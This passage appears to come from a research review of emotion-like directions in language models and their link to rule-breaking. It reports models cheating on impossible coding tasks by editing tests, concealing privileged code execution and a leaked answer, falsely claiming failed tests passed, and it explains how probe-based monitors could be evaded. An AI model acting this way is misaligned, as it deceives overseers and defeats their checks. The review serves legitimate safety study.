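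Their work also shows how easily one could misread a test of repair. They gave the steered model a button that was supposed to bring relief, and compared a real version with a sham. Under pain steering, the model pressed the button again more often after the sham than after the real one, by 58 percentage points. Steering in a random direction produced a gap of 52 points, so the behaviour depended mostly on whether any steering was still on. Without that comparison, the model would have seemed to be trying to end its pain. A model that fixed what it had done wrong under guilt steering might likewise be reacting to the steering itself rather than to guilt.

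A direct test could use the impossible programming tasks, with an extra stage in which the model can report what it did and restore the original tests. Researchers would steer in two separate periods:

- Before the first edit, they would measure how often the model cheats. If guilt is a brake, adding it should reduce cheating and subtracting it should increase cheating. If guilt only registers a violation, neither should matter much. If it is part of general distress, adding it should increase cheating, as desperation does, and the effect should disappear once they remove what guilt shares with other unpleasant emotions.
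- After the edit, they would measure whether the model discloses the specific change and undoes it, and ignore how often it says sorry. Starting from the same unsteered cheating runs would ensure that every version of the model had the same offence to admit.

Both parts would need random directions, sadness and a politeness direction for comparison, and some doses no larger than the changes that occur naturally.

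The test should also include runs in which the model has done nothing wrong. A guilt direction comes mostly from stories about people who have already done something bad, so adding it before a violation might make the model represent itself as already guilty rather than anticipate guilt. The model might then confess to edits it never made or undo good work.

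## Are these emotions, or situations described in emotional words?

Even a clean steering experiment would not establish whether a guilt direction represents the feeling of guilt, the circumstances around it, or both. A direction built from stories about guilty people could represent any of these, because the people in those stories have also broken a rule and may face consequences. Peiris sets out two hypotheses about what the emotion directions in Claude measure.

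If these representations are functional emotions, the model has internal states that work like emotions and drive its behaviour. Desperation becomes active where a person would be desperate, narrows the actions the model considers and pushes it towards extreme measures. If they reflect situational contexts, the model represents how tight its constraints are, how likely it is that someone is watching, how many options remain and whether it can undo the consequences. It then continues as such situations usually do in its training text, where an agent that is running out of options takes extreme measures and an agent with a violation to hide covers its tracks. Emotion directions pick up part of this situational information because people describe situations in emotional language.

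Suppose a model represented its situation with only two numbers, one for how few options remain and one for how closely someone is watching. If stories about desperate people differ from other stories only in the first number, the desperation direction will measure only that number. The situations (8, 1) and (8, 9) would then get the same desperation reading, although only the second gives the model a reason to hide what it does.

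The usual method of finding emotion directions can't show whether they represent emotions or the circumstances that go with those emotions. It finds whatever distinguishes stories about one emotion from stories about the others, which could be either. Under both hypotheses, the directions should respond to emotional text and form a human-like map, and steering with them should change behaviour.

### Three kinds of episode

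Peiris therefore uses the system card for Claude Mythos Preview to look for cases where the predictions differ. Pleasant emotions preceded destructive actions, while desperation rose before some reward hacking. The system card does not connect these two findings. It also describes two sessions in which the model concealed a violation.

In one of these, the model found a way to run code with privileges it was not meant to have, and it designed the code to disable itself afterwards. Anthropic found that features for strategic manipulation and concealed actions were active while the model did this. In the other, the model came across a leaked answer and hid the fact. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search that exposed the answer, which suggests that it found the answer by accident. Features for cheating and for privileged information became active once the answer appeared.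 When the model reasoned that it had not meant to see the answer, features for rationalising theft and "just following orders" were active.

Emotion readings would be especially useful here, because a cover-up is where one would look for anything like guilt. But Peiris points out that the system card applies different tools to different episodes.

| Kind of episode | Emotion directions reported | SAE features reported |
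|---|---|---|
| Destructive actions | Yes | Yes |
| Repeated failure followed by cheating | Yes | No |
| Concealment | No | Yes |

Peiris argues that the situational hypothesis explains all three kinds of episode with one mechanism, in which the model continues the pattern that fits its situation. The functional-emotion hypothesis requires a different emotion for each kind, and perhaps none for concealment, so the hypothesis is hard to refute.

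This argument is weaker than it looks. People also break rules for different emotional reasons, so it is consistent with a theory of emotion that models do too. "Situation" is also at least as flexible as "emotion", since for any behaviour one can describe a situation that would usually lead to it, and Peiris wrote the three descriptions after seeing the results. A more convincing test would use unemotional text to build directions for the likelihood of being watched or the reversibility of an action, then check whether they predict misconduct better than emotion directions do.

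### Running both tools on the same episodes

Peiris proposes applying emotion probes to the concealment episodes. If the emotion readings stayed flat while the concealment features were strongly active, the emotion directions would fail to capture something important for safety. The session with the self-disabling code is particularly suitable for this test because the tool that translates activations into words produced descriptions of excitement while the model built the exploit, but purely strategic descriptions while the model hid it.

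Peiris would also look for SAE features in the episodes of repeated failure. If features for reward hacking became active before or as desperation rose, Peiris would conclude that desperation only accompanied the situation. One could also measure how similar the concealment features are to the emotion directions, which needs no new transcripts.

These tests would be easy to run and worth running, but they would settle less than Peiris suggests. Flat readings during concealment would show that a monitor based on emotions misses some misconduct. They wouldn't show that desperation plays no part in cheating, since functional emotions could contribute to some violations without contributing to all of them. High readings would also be inconclusive, because they could reflect the situation of hiding something from a watchful colleague, which people describe in emotional words.

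The timing test has a similar problem. People usually evaluate a situation before they have an emotion about it, so a feature for the situation should become active first even if desperation then causes the cheating. There are also only two concealment transcripts.

### Steering with a proxy

Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 towards desperation increased reward hacking, though the text could still sound composed, and steering it towards calm made cheating rarer. Peiris's note first reports the desperation result correctly, but later contradicts itself by saying that the same experiment changed the tone of the output but not the behaviour. It uses this mistaken description to warn that steering towards calm might leave dangerous behaviour intact. The warning might still hold for other kinds of misconduct, but this experiment doesn't support it.

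However, a direction can change behaviour without being what the model normally uses. Suppose later layers respond only to a direction *s*, for running out of options, and that the desperation direction *e* partly overlaps with it. Then

movement along *s* = steering strength × cosine similarity of *e* and *s*

If the direction for desperation has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with *s*, the direction for running out of options, then adding desperation at a strength of 0.2 also moves the activation by 0.1 along *s*. That shift may make the model cheat more even if no later layer responds to desperation itself. Conversely, steering along *s* might increase cheating only because *s* overlaps with desperation. Steering alone therefore can't distinguish between the hypotheses.

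Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison by splitting task badness into a mood part and a task part. Subtracting the mood part reduced Qwen's cheating much more than subtracting the task part did. The task part is perpendicular to all 53 of their emotion directions, so its effect supports Peiris's claim that emotion directions miss something relevant. But if the emotion directions were only a weak representation of the circumstances, the task part should have had the larger effect. A direction for impossible tasks, perhaps the study's nearest match to Peiris's narrowing options, reduced cheating barely more than nostalgia did.

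This is evidence against the view that emotion directions are a poor proxy for what drives cheating in Qwen. They could still be a good proxy, since the mood part may itself represent circumstances.

Under strong steering, distress and the assessment of the situation become hard to separate. In runs where Qwen did not cheat, 99% of its replies to a rejection pointed out the contradictory tests when the team subtracted task badness at a strength of 0.25, but only 54% did at 0.375 and 10% at 0.5. Strong steering against desperation also disrupted the recognition of failure. Peiris would expect this overlap, but so would a psychologist who regards the evaluation of a situation as part of an emotion.

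Researchers could separate emotion from circumstances by using stories that vary each independently. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues had the models write some stories about stalled tasks in which little was at stake and everyone stayed calm, but none about a desperate character whose work was going well. With all four combinations of calm or desperate characters and good or bad progress, researchers could build one direction that varies only the emotion and another that varies only the circumstances, then steer with each at the same strength.

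### What steering can and can't prove

Any such comparison would still rely on artificial changes to the activations. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested whether a successful steering vector recreates the state a model is in when it does the same thing naturally. They showed a Llama model English words with Spanish translations, so that it would translate the next word. They also made a version with the translations shuffled, which obscured the task, and built a steering vector that made the model translate even after the shuffled examples. They repeated the experiment on a Qwen model with present and past tenses.

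The effective steering vectors were much longer than the typical natural difference between the model's activations after correct examples and after shuffled ones: 26 times as long in Llama and 77 times as long in Qwen. The table gives the effect of three interventions at a single layer, as a percentage of the effect of copying the natural activations at that layer and every later one.

| Intervention at one layer | Llama | Qwen |
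|---|---|---|
| Steering vector at full size | 82.4% | 54.4% |
| Steering vector scaled to the natural difference | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| Natural activation copied in | −1.5% | 1.4% |

The full-sized vectors worked, but they did not recreate anything the model does naturally at that layer. The same may be true of emotion steering, which has also used strengths far above natural levels. In the last row, even the natural activation did almost nothing when copied into one layer, probably because the relevant information is spread over several layers. So an emotion may still matter in ordinary use even if adding it at natural strength has no effect, as in the experiment on trust by Kumar and colleagues.

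Random vectors are also a weak control. In Llama, only the vector for the right task had much effect. In Qwen, three other meaningful vectors of the same length worked at least as well as the right one, with effects of 61% to 67%, while a random vector had an effect of only 18%. Comparing the right vector only with a random one in Qwen would have wrongly suggested that the effect was specific to the task. The nostalgia comparison in the cheating experiments guards against this mistake.

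Shih and colleagues also give an example of stronger evidence. They trained models to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. They then changed the activations at one written state to represent a different state, without changing the text. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the altered state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% after random changes. When the researchers chose a different next move, the result changed to match. The model was evidently using the altered state, rather than just being pushed towards a particular answer.

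A comparable result for guilt would be a vector whose effect depended on what the model had done. After the same intervention, the model would restore a file if it had deleted one, correct a figure if it had invented one, and carry on as normal if it had done no harm. A vector that only made apologetic text more likely would produce a similar apology in each case.

Large doses also have side effects. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests this is likely because steering can push activations outside the range that later layers learned to handle, which produces incoherent text. The right dose may also vary between prompts. According to *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026), some directions that detect a concept well may have the opposite of the intended effect when used for steering. This might have happened when Hong steered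 Llama towards pleasant emotions and its ratings of activities fell.

#### The route an intervention takes

Even a well-controlled effect may work through parts of the network that the model does not ordinarily use for the behaviour. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* tested this for refusal and sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B. When the study removed the contribution of 3,000 connections that help produce the refusal direction, the model's tendency to refuse collapsed. Restoring only the activation's original component along that direction recovered 94% of the loss, which suggests that, in this model and test, those connections affected refusal almost entirely through the direction.

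The results for sycophancy were different. Steering against a sycophancy direction reduced the model's sycophancy score from 80.2 to 38.7, and about 4% of the later connections were enough to carry this effect. The study then compared runs with instructions to be sycophantic and runs with instructions to do the opposite. Replacing the component along the direction with its value from the opposite run removed only 30% of the difference between them, while replacing everything except that component removed 49%. So although steering had a large effect, the direction accounted for less than a third of the sycophancy that ordinary instructions produced.

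Nobody seems to have published the same experiment for desperation. Researchers would take a run that is about to end in cheating, replace its desperation reading with the one from a matched honest run, and measure how much less likely the model is to cheat. They would then replace everything except the desperation reading. This would use natural values and quantify how much of the cheating depends on desperation, which Peiris's cross-check of tools cannot do. The experiment would have to cover several layers at once, given what Shih and colleagues found.

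Measuring the similarity between directions cannot replace such tests. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) compares refusal vectors produced by three methods in two small models. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, yet the sets of connections that carried their effects overlapped by about 90% or more. Likewise, an emotion direction and a situation direction could have low cosine similarity at one layer and still act through the same later computations.

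### Do the directions do what emotions do?

Even if experiments showed that desperation drives Claude to cheat, Goldenberg and Gross would still hesitate to call the desperation an emotion. In their account, emotions have two functions. They interpret whether a situation is new, whether it matters to the person, whether the person can control it and who caused it. They also change how the person processes everything else. Fear narrows attention to the threat, speeds up decisions and favours emotional material in memory. Guilt motivates the person to repair the damage. These changes last longer than a reflex and fade as the situation resolves.

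Goldenberg and Gross grant that Claude does some interpretation, since its emotion representations respond flexibly to context. But they object to treating a consistent direction for fear as evidence of a fearful state. Brain-imaging research has not found a consistent signature for each human emotion, and fear produces different patterns in different people and on different occasions. They think a pattern that is always the same looks more like knowledge of what the word "fear" means than a fearful state.

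This objection puts too much weight on the consistency of the directions. Researchers obtain a fear direction by averaging over many stories, so they get a single direction however much the stories differ, and it can't show that every instance of fear looks the same inside Claude. A fair comparison with the brain would require measuring how much the activations vary between, say, fear of an illness and fear of a reprimand.

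The objection about reorganisation is more serious. Goldenberg and Gross argue that every pass through the network has the same structure, and that emotion representations influence the output just as any other feature of the context does. They see no narrowing of attention, no faster decisions and no lasting change in motivation.

Although a model's structure is fixed, it calculates afresh for each token how much to draw on each earlier token. A defender of functional emotions can therefore reply that a fear direction could concentrate attention on the threatening parts of a prompt. The closest evidence, which concerns refusal, suggests that steering may not work this way. When Cheng and colleagues steered three models with refusal directions but held every attention score at its unsteered value, steering lost only 8.83% of its effectiveness. It mostly changed what information the models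 took from earlier text, and depended little on changing which parts they attended to. Repeating the experiment with fear or desperation directions would directly test one of Goldenberg and Gross's criteria.

The defender has a better case on decision speed and duration. A model can't think faster, but it can write more or less before acting. Qwen gave up honest attempts sooner when Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues added task badness, and Mythos Preview paused to think slightly less often when Anthropic steered it towards pleasant emotions. Task badness also rose over about ten turns in Qwen and fell once the model had cheated, which is roughly the time course that Goldenberg and Gross describe. But the transcript still contained all the earlier failures, so Qwen may have reassessed the situation at each turn, without any state that lasted.

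Goldenberg and Gross don't think an emotion requires a body. They point out that a group under threat can show something like fear, with shared attention and faster decisions, although no single body contains it. For a model, they would accept as evidence sustained changes in its attention, its speed and the kinds of response it gives.

#### A disagreement partly about words

Williams quotes the researchers who studied Claude as saying their results show that models represent emotion concepts and that these influence behaviour, but not that models feel emotions as people do. They add that the distinction may not matter for understanding what a model does. Goldenberg and Gross also conclude that Claude has learned to represent emotional concepts, so much of the dispute is over whether that should be called "functional emotion".

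Naming a representation after an emotion creates expectations about how the model will follow norms. Someone who hears that a model has functional guilt will expect it to repair damage, as guilty people do, but whether it does so is untested.

Williams also points to explanations that Peiris's two hypotheses leave out. An internal state that seems pleasant or unpleasant could be a preference, a judgement about what is valuable, or a belief about someone's feelings. An actor, for example, keeps track of an injured character's pain without being in pain. A model could even believe it has feelings when it has none.

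In a study that Williams examines, Ren and colleagues showed 56 models pairs of conversations and asked which had made them happier. They also trained probes on the internal activations of 12 of the models. These probes predicted the models' choices with 82.9% accuracy, nearly as well as a statistical model fitted to the choices themselves. The models evidently ranked the conversations consistently. But a model could produce the same ranking by judging which conversations would please an assistant, without being in a better or worse state after any of them.

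Williams proposes a stricter requirement, that a pleasant state should motivate a system to continue or repeat what it is doing, and an unpleasant state should motivate it to stop or avoid doing it. The evidence that models meet this requirement is mixed. OLMo-2-32B removed unpleasant steering in Berg and Kaiser's experiment, but seldom used a similar tool to remove the pain direction.

A judgement that an action is forbidden could make a model follow a rule without meeting this requirement, just as people often stop at a red light without feeling much. An "unsafe code" feature that leads to refusals, as in Mythos Preview, might be such a judgement. So even if researchers showed that a representation with an emotional label keeps a model from breaking a rule, they would still have to show that the emotion, rather than the judgement, has this effect.

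### The objection from character

Zare accepts that emotion representations affect what Claude does but denies that this makes them the model's own emotions. A model has to use its concept of fear to predict what a frightened character will do, so changing the concept changes the text, much as making a character more afraid changes a novel's plot. Zare thinks better evidence would be a state that tracks the system's own history and prospects and that the emotional concepts in human text cannot fully explain.

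Zare also applies four standards that the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein proposed for beliefs in language models. A representation should be accurate, be coherent, work the same way across topics and affect the output. Emotion representations best meet the last standard, because steering them changes behaviour. They are partly coherent, since similar emotions have similar representations, but Zare finds no systematic test of whether they stay consistent when the text is rephrased. Accuracy has no real equivalent because emotions are not true or false, and the closest standard is whether an emotion is appropriate to the situation.

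Zare argues that only an account of character can say what is appropriate, and takes one from Aristotle. Two people may both return a lost wallet, one against a strong inclination to keep it and the other because feeling and reason agree. Only the second has the virtue, although their behaviour is the same. In Zare's account, a system needs three things to have a character of its own:

- something at stake, such as a battery that it must keep charged
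- a past that changes how it responds later, and that it does more than look up
- a model of itself that connects this past to lasting values

Current language models mostly lack these. Zare cites findings that models' expressed values became less stable as conversations grew longer, and that steering changed a model's apparent character traits. A persona that someone can adjust with a vector seems to Zare more like a setting than a commitment.

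How much this matters depends on what guilt is supposed to do. A momentary state could stop a single violation even in a system that has no character. People with severe amnesia can presumably feel bad about a vase they have just broken, and Zare allows that a simple robot with real stakes might have brief emotions without a character. But guilt also changes later conduct, because people remember how bad they felt and avoid doing the same thing again. A model whose weights no longer change can learn from guilt in this way only through its context or stored notes. So Zare's objection is strongest against the idea that guilt could make a model reliable over time.

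Zare suggests testing whether a model has real stakes by giving it a budget, such as a limited number of tool calls. In one condition the budget would actually run out, and in the other the model would only read that it was running out. If the real limit reorganised the model's planning and the description did not, the model would be responding to more than text. Claude's desperation direction became active when Claude recognised that it had used much of its computing budget, but a description of the same shortage might have had the same effect.

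To test for a lasting disposition, Zare would disturb a model's activations for some time, stop, and check whether the model returned to appropriate behaviour in new contexts. Zare would compare it with a second model that behaves equally well in ordinary tests, but because of a prompt or training on the signs of being tested. If both recovered equally well, the test would not distinguish a disposition from mere compliance.

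Recovery would not prove that the disposition was good, since a bad one can be just as stable. Zare also warns that a system with something to lose may become dangerous when protecting it. Giving a model the stakes it would need to have guilt of its own could therefore make it harder to keep within its rules.

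## Can developers use these representations to keep models within the rules?

Developers can monitor a model's desperation reading and treat a rise as a warning that the model may cheat. This works whether the reading represents an emotion or a hopeless situation, as long as it rises before the model cheats. Developers can also steer the model while it works or retrain it so that failure affects it differently. Monitoring is the safest of the three because it leaves the model unchanged.

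### Searching the training transcripts

Anthropic monitored Claude Mythos Preview's activations during reinforcement learning, the first time it had done so on this scale. It started with a list of concepts that included reward hacking, unsafe behaviour, deception, awareness of being tested, and distress. An automated process built contrasting pairs of texts for these concepts and used them to find matching SAE features. Anthropic added features that had stood out when it investigated individual transcripts. It then flagged transcripts with readings in the top 1%, had Claude sort them, and had people read the most concerning groups, the same procedure that found the guilt episode.

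The sorting and reading are essential because most flags will be false alarms. Suppose a model misbehaves in 100 of 100,000 transcripts, and a feature flags half of these and 1% of the rest. That gives 50 correct flags and 999 false ones, so only about one flagged transcript in 21 contains misbehaviour. Using more features produces more false alarms. If 50 unrelated features each flagged 1% of harmless transcripts, about 40% of those transcripts would be flagged by at least one feature.

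In one flagged transcript, Mythos Preview searched the file system for the criteria for grading its work and found them while a "strategic manipulation" feature was active. In another, it decided that its browser tools were not enough for a task and opened an application menu to run system commands while features for stealthy investigation and bypassing security were active. Neither case involved an emotion feature, so a monitor that used only emotion readings could well have missed both.

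### Why not train on the readings?

Anthropic never used feature activations directly as a training signal. Penalising a model whenever its desperation reading rose, for example, would favour any change that lowered the reading, including changes that hid the problem.

Suppose the residual stream has two numbers, the desperation probe measures the first, and a desperate passage produces (3, 0). Training might change this to (0, 0), which removes the representation, or to (0, 3), which moves the same information to the number the probe doesn't measure. The reading is 0 in both cases. In the second, later layers could learn to use the new location, and the model would keep cheating without setting off the monitor.

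Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that the monitor had flagged. This may create a weak version of the same pressure, because the tasks that remain are the ones the monitor doesn't flag. But fixing these problems doesn't adjust the weights to lower the probe's reading, so the model has much less opportunity to learn to evade the probe.

Activations can also be a poor training target for more ordinary reasons. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways to stop Gemma 3 27B from becoming frustrated when users kept rejecting its answers. One method trained the model to give the kind of reply it would give without the rejections. The other three trained its internal activations to stay the same with and without them. In conversations with up to 20 rejections, training on replies brought frustration close to zero, while all three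 activation methods made it worse and weakened the model's refusals of harmful requests. None of the methods penalised distress detected by a probe, so the failure is not evidence that the model hid anything, but it suggests that developers can't count on a change in activations to produce the behaviour they want.

### Following the change within a run

Most of Qwen3.6-27B's honest runs at some point reached the level of task badness at which other runs cheated, so Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues recommend that monitors track how the state changes within a run. The invented figures below, given as a percentage of the residual stream's length, illustrate this.

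| Run | Average 10 to 20 turns ago | Average over the last three turns | Change | What the model does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.6% | 5.8% | +0.2 | Keeps trying honest fixes |
| B | 3.0% | 5.2% | +2.2 | Edits the tests |

A fixed threshold of 5.5% flags the honest run, run A, and misses the one that is about to cheat. A rule that flags any rise of more than 1.5 points classifies both runs correctly. Run A's reading might be high throughout because of its task or the wording of its instructions, and comparing each run with its own earlier readings removes such differences. By the time a typical Qwen run cheated, its task badness was higher than in 95% of its earlier turns.

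A live monitor would probably be less accurate than the published score of 0.77 suggests. The researchers knew when each run had cheated and measured the rise at that point, and they measured each honest run at one comparable turn. A live monitor has to check every turn, so it could raise a false alarm at dozens of points in a long honest run. The rule also needs earlier readings to compare with, and Gemma usually opened the competitor's document after at most one rejection, before any trend could appear. In GPT-OSS, task badness didn't rise before cheating, so developers would have to validate the rule for each model.

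Developers would also have to decide what to do when the monitor raises an alarm. *Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) cut off extremely frustrated replies shortly before the end and had several models continue them. No model consistently recovered. But Jhaveri and colleagues found that frustration in Gemma's replies fell almost to zero when the next message was neutral, although the model still rated its own feelings as more negative. Stopping a reply and starting a new turn may therefore work better than letting the model continue.

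### Correcting refusals of distressed users

Steering offers a way to correct behaviour as it happens. Miao and colleagues designed a method called EmoRSS to reduce unnecessary refusals when a user expresses distress. They first find the layer where a probe best separates requests the model refuses from requests it answers. They then select the 32 SAE features most closely aligned with the refusal direction, and measure how these features change on average when an emotional opening precedes a request. Just before the model starts its reply, they apply

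new activation = old activation − ρ × average change

Setting ρ = 1 subtracts exactly the average change, but this lowered Llama 3.1 8B's refusals of harmless requests only from 21.35% to 18.75%. Miao and colleagues therefore chose much larger values, 20 for Llama and 10 for Qwen3-8B. The table shows the results with these values. Its last row gives scores on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

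| | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen3, before | Qwen3, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused harmless requests | 21.35% | 7.29% | 22.91% | 7.29% |
| Complied with harmful requests | 0% | 0% | 0.52% | 2.08% |
| General knowledge score | 58.4% | 60.3% | 65.0% | 61.5% |

Qwen3 complied with four of the 64 harmful HarmBench requests instead of one. That is a small increase on this test, but the models had refused nearly all of these requests to begin with. Subtracting 10 or 20 times the average change might have a larger effect on borderline requests.

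At this strength, Llama ended up refusing distressed users less often than it had originally refused calm ones (17.19%), so the method seems to lower refusals in general rather than only undo the effect of distress. If a developer switched it on only for distressed users, people with harmful requests could trigger it by claiming to be upset. The method also turned 18 of the 61 answers in which Qwen3 had acknowledged the user's feelings into plain answers, and some users would miss the acknowledgment.

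Limiting the intervention to features related to refusal was important. When Miao and colleagues subtracted the whole emotional shift from Llama's activations, refusals of harmless requests fell to 1.56%, but the knowledge score fell to 24.1%, about the same as guessing. Developers can easily detect such damage with an ordinary capability test.

### A model that can't see its own failures

Standard tests are much less likely to catch the damage from suppressing a model's response to failure. The table shows how Qwen behaved on an impossible programming task as Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues subtracted more and more task badness from it. The last column excludes runs in which Qwen cheated.

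| Strength subtracted | Runs in which Qwen cheated | Replies to a rejection that pointed out the contradictory tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 39% | 99% |
| 0.375 | 10% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 10% |

At a strength of 0.5, Qwen repeatedly stated in 13 of 20 runs that the tests had passed, even right after a message that they had failed. In one run, it took the F marking the failed test in a row of results as confirmation that the test had passed. A model that believes it has succeeded has little reason to cheat, but its false reports could do as much harm, because the user would receive broken code with an assurance that it worked.

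Qwen's benchmark scores barely reflected this. They fell by 5.8 points on school mathematics and 3.7 points on a test of knowledge and reasoning, and hardly changed for following instructions or recognising unanswerable questions. Someone might accept those losses to end the cheating. But such benchmarks mostly measure whether a model answers questions correctly. They don't test whether it notices when it is told that its attempt has failed.

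Testing the steered model on a solvable version of the programming task didn't reveal the problem either, because Qwen solved it in all 20 runs. A model that always reports passing looks accurate when it has passed, so developers have to include tasks the model fails and compare its reports with the actual results.

Evaluations also usually start with a new conversation, in which nothing has gone wrong yet. Jhaveri and colleagues propose giving models a history of success or failure before testing them. They argue that safety training may hold better in some of the resulting states than in others, and that the more pleasant states could lead to flattery and excessive compliance.

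### Changing the task

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suggest changing how an agent learns that it has failed. Soligo and colleagues tried something close to this with Gemma 3 27B on impossible number puzzles. They told the model that it was naturally calm and added reassurance to each rejection, such as a remark that proving a puzzle impossible also counted as a win. Average frustration fell from 4.3 to 2 on a ten-point scale, but 10.5% of replies still showed strong frustration. They didn't measure cheating. The remark about proving a puzzle impossible might reduce cheating even if it didn't reduce frustration, because it offers the model an honest way to finish. Adding it is easy, but developers can't control how every user or program will word a rejection.

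Developers have more control over the tasks used in training. Qwen's task badness fell once it had cheated, and Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues worry that rewarding such a cheat would strengthen the link between mounting failure and cheating. Removing impossible tasks would prevent that. Anthropic sometimes used signs of negative emotion to find and fix badly framed tasks in Mythos Preview's training. This seems a particularly good use for an imperfect probe, because a person can check whether the task is faulty, and a false alarm wastes little time.

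But users will still set impossible tasks. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that the negative emotion Claude Mythos 5.1 expresses in deployment comes almost entirely from failing at tasks. A model trained only on solvable tasks gets no practice in admitting that something can't be done. Developers might do better to remove the accidentally impossible tasks but keep some deliberately impossible ones, and reward the model for accurately explaining why those can't be done.

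Another approach, called inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that a shortcut is allowed, so that it doesn't learn that it is the kind of model that breaks rules. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues speculate that this also separates pressure from cheating, but they didn't test it. Gautam and colleagues studied models that had learned harmful behaviour under such instructions, and note that restoring the instruction, or a paraphrase of it, can bring the behaviour back. Further training on the models' own harmless replies brought the harmful behaviour close to zero.

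### Noticing failure without the distress

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues would like models to notice failure without the pressure that comes with it. Post-training can change how much distress models express. Soligo and colleagues found that Gemma, Qwen and OLMo expressed similar amounts after pretraining, but post-training increased it in Gemma and reduced it in the other two. Training Gemma to imitate 650 calm replies didn't help. Direct preference optimisation on 280 pairs of frustrated and calm replies cut the share of highly frustrated replies from 35% to 0.3%, with no loss on tests of mathematics and reasoning.

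Such training could teach a model to sound calm while the internal state continues to influence it. Soligo and colleagues found evidence against this in Gemma. Training only the layers from 40 onward, where changes might affect little more than wording, didn't work well, while training layers 30 to 35 worked almost as well as training all of them. Emotion readings in the middle layers also fell, even on text that expressed strong frustration. Soligo and colleagues warn that a more capable model might learn to hide its state, and would prefer developers to prevent the distress earlier in post-training.

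Jhaveri and colleagues tested whether less frustration also means less rule-breaking. They trained versions of Gemma 3 27B on 6,000 of its own correct solutions to mathematics problems, retold in a calm or neutral tone. They also trained some versions on 1,500 examples in which the model found and fixed a planted error. They trained two others on a joyful persona or on invented documents that presented failure in a better light. Every version then continued the same conversations, in which users had rejected the original model's answers seven times, so a version's own calmer replies couldn't explain its calmer activations.

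The original model misbehaved 64.7% of the time. The table gives changes from the original in percentage points. The third column shows the extra drop in misbehaviour after rejections compared with neutral replies. Only the last two figures in that column are clearly different from zero.

| Training | Misbehaviour after rejections | Extra misbehaviour caused by rejection | Repair of errors planted in its reasoning |
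|---|---|---|---|
| Calm solutions and error review | −18.5 | −3.8 | +3.3 to +5.5 |
| Neutral solutions and error review | −16.3 | +2.0 | about the same |
| Calm solutions only | −11.7 | +2.6 | −2.0 to −3.2 |
| Joyful persona | −29.2 | −12.5 | −5.2 |
| Documents reframing failure | −39.1 | −18.7 | −22.7 |

The two kinds of training that made the model less sensitive to rejection also made it worse at repairing errors. This resembles the trade-off in Qwen, where strong steering stopped the model from cheating but also from recognizing failure. The finding also supports Jhaveri and colleagues' view that developers should keep these states within a safe range instead of making models as cheerful as possible or removing the states altogether. They argue that something like frustration may help a model decide when to change its approach.

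Calm solutions with error review look like the best compromise, but they probably didn't work mainly by reducing distress. Misbehaviour fell about as much after neutral replies, when there was little distress to reduce. The frustration reading fell by 0.42 standard deviations, a difference that in the original model was associated with about 3 percentage points less misbehaviour. Jhaveri and colleagues measured a drop of 18.5 points, so most of the improvement must have come from something else, perhaps a stronger habit of working through problems. The error-repair test also used only school mathematics, so it is still unclear whether this version of the model would admit that a programming task was impossible.
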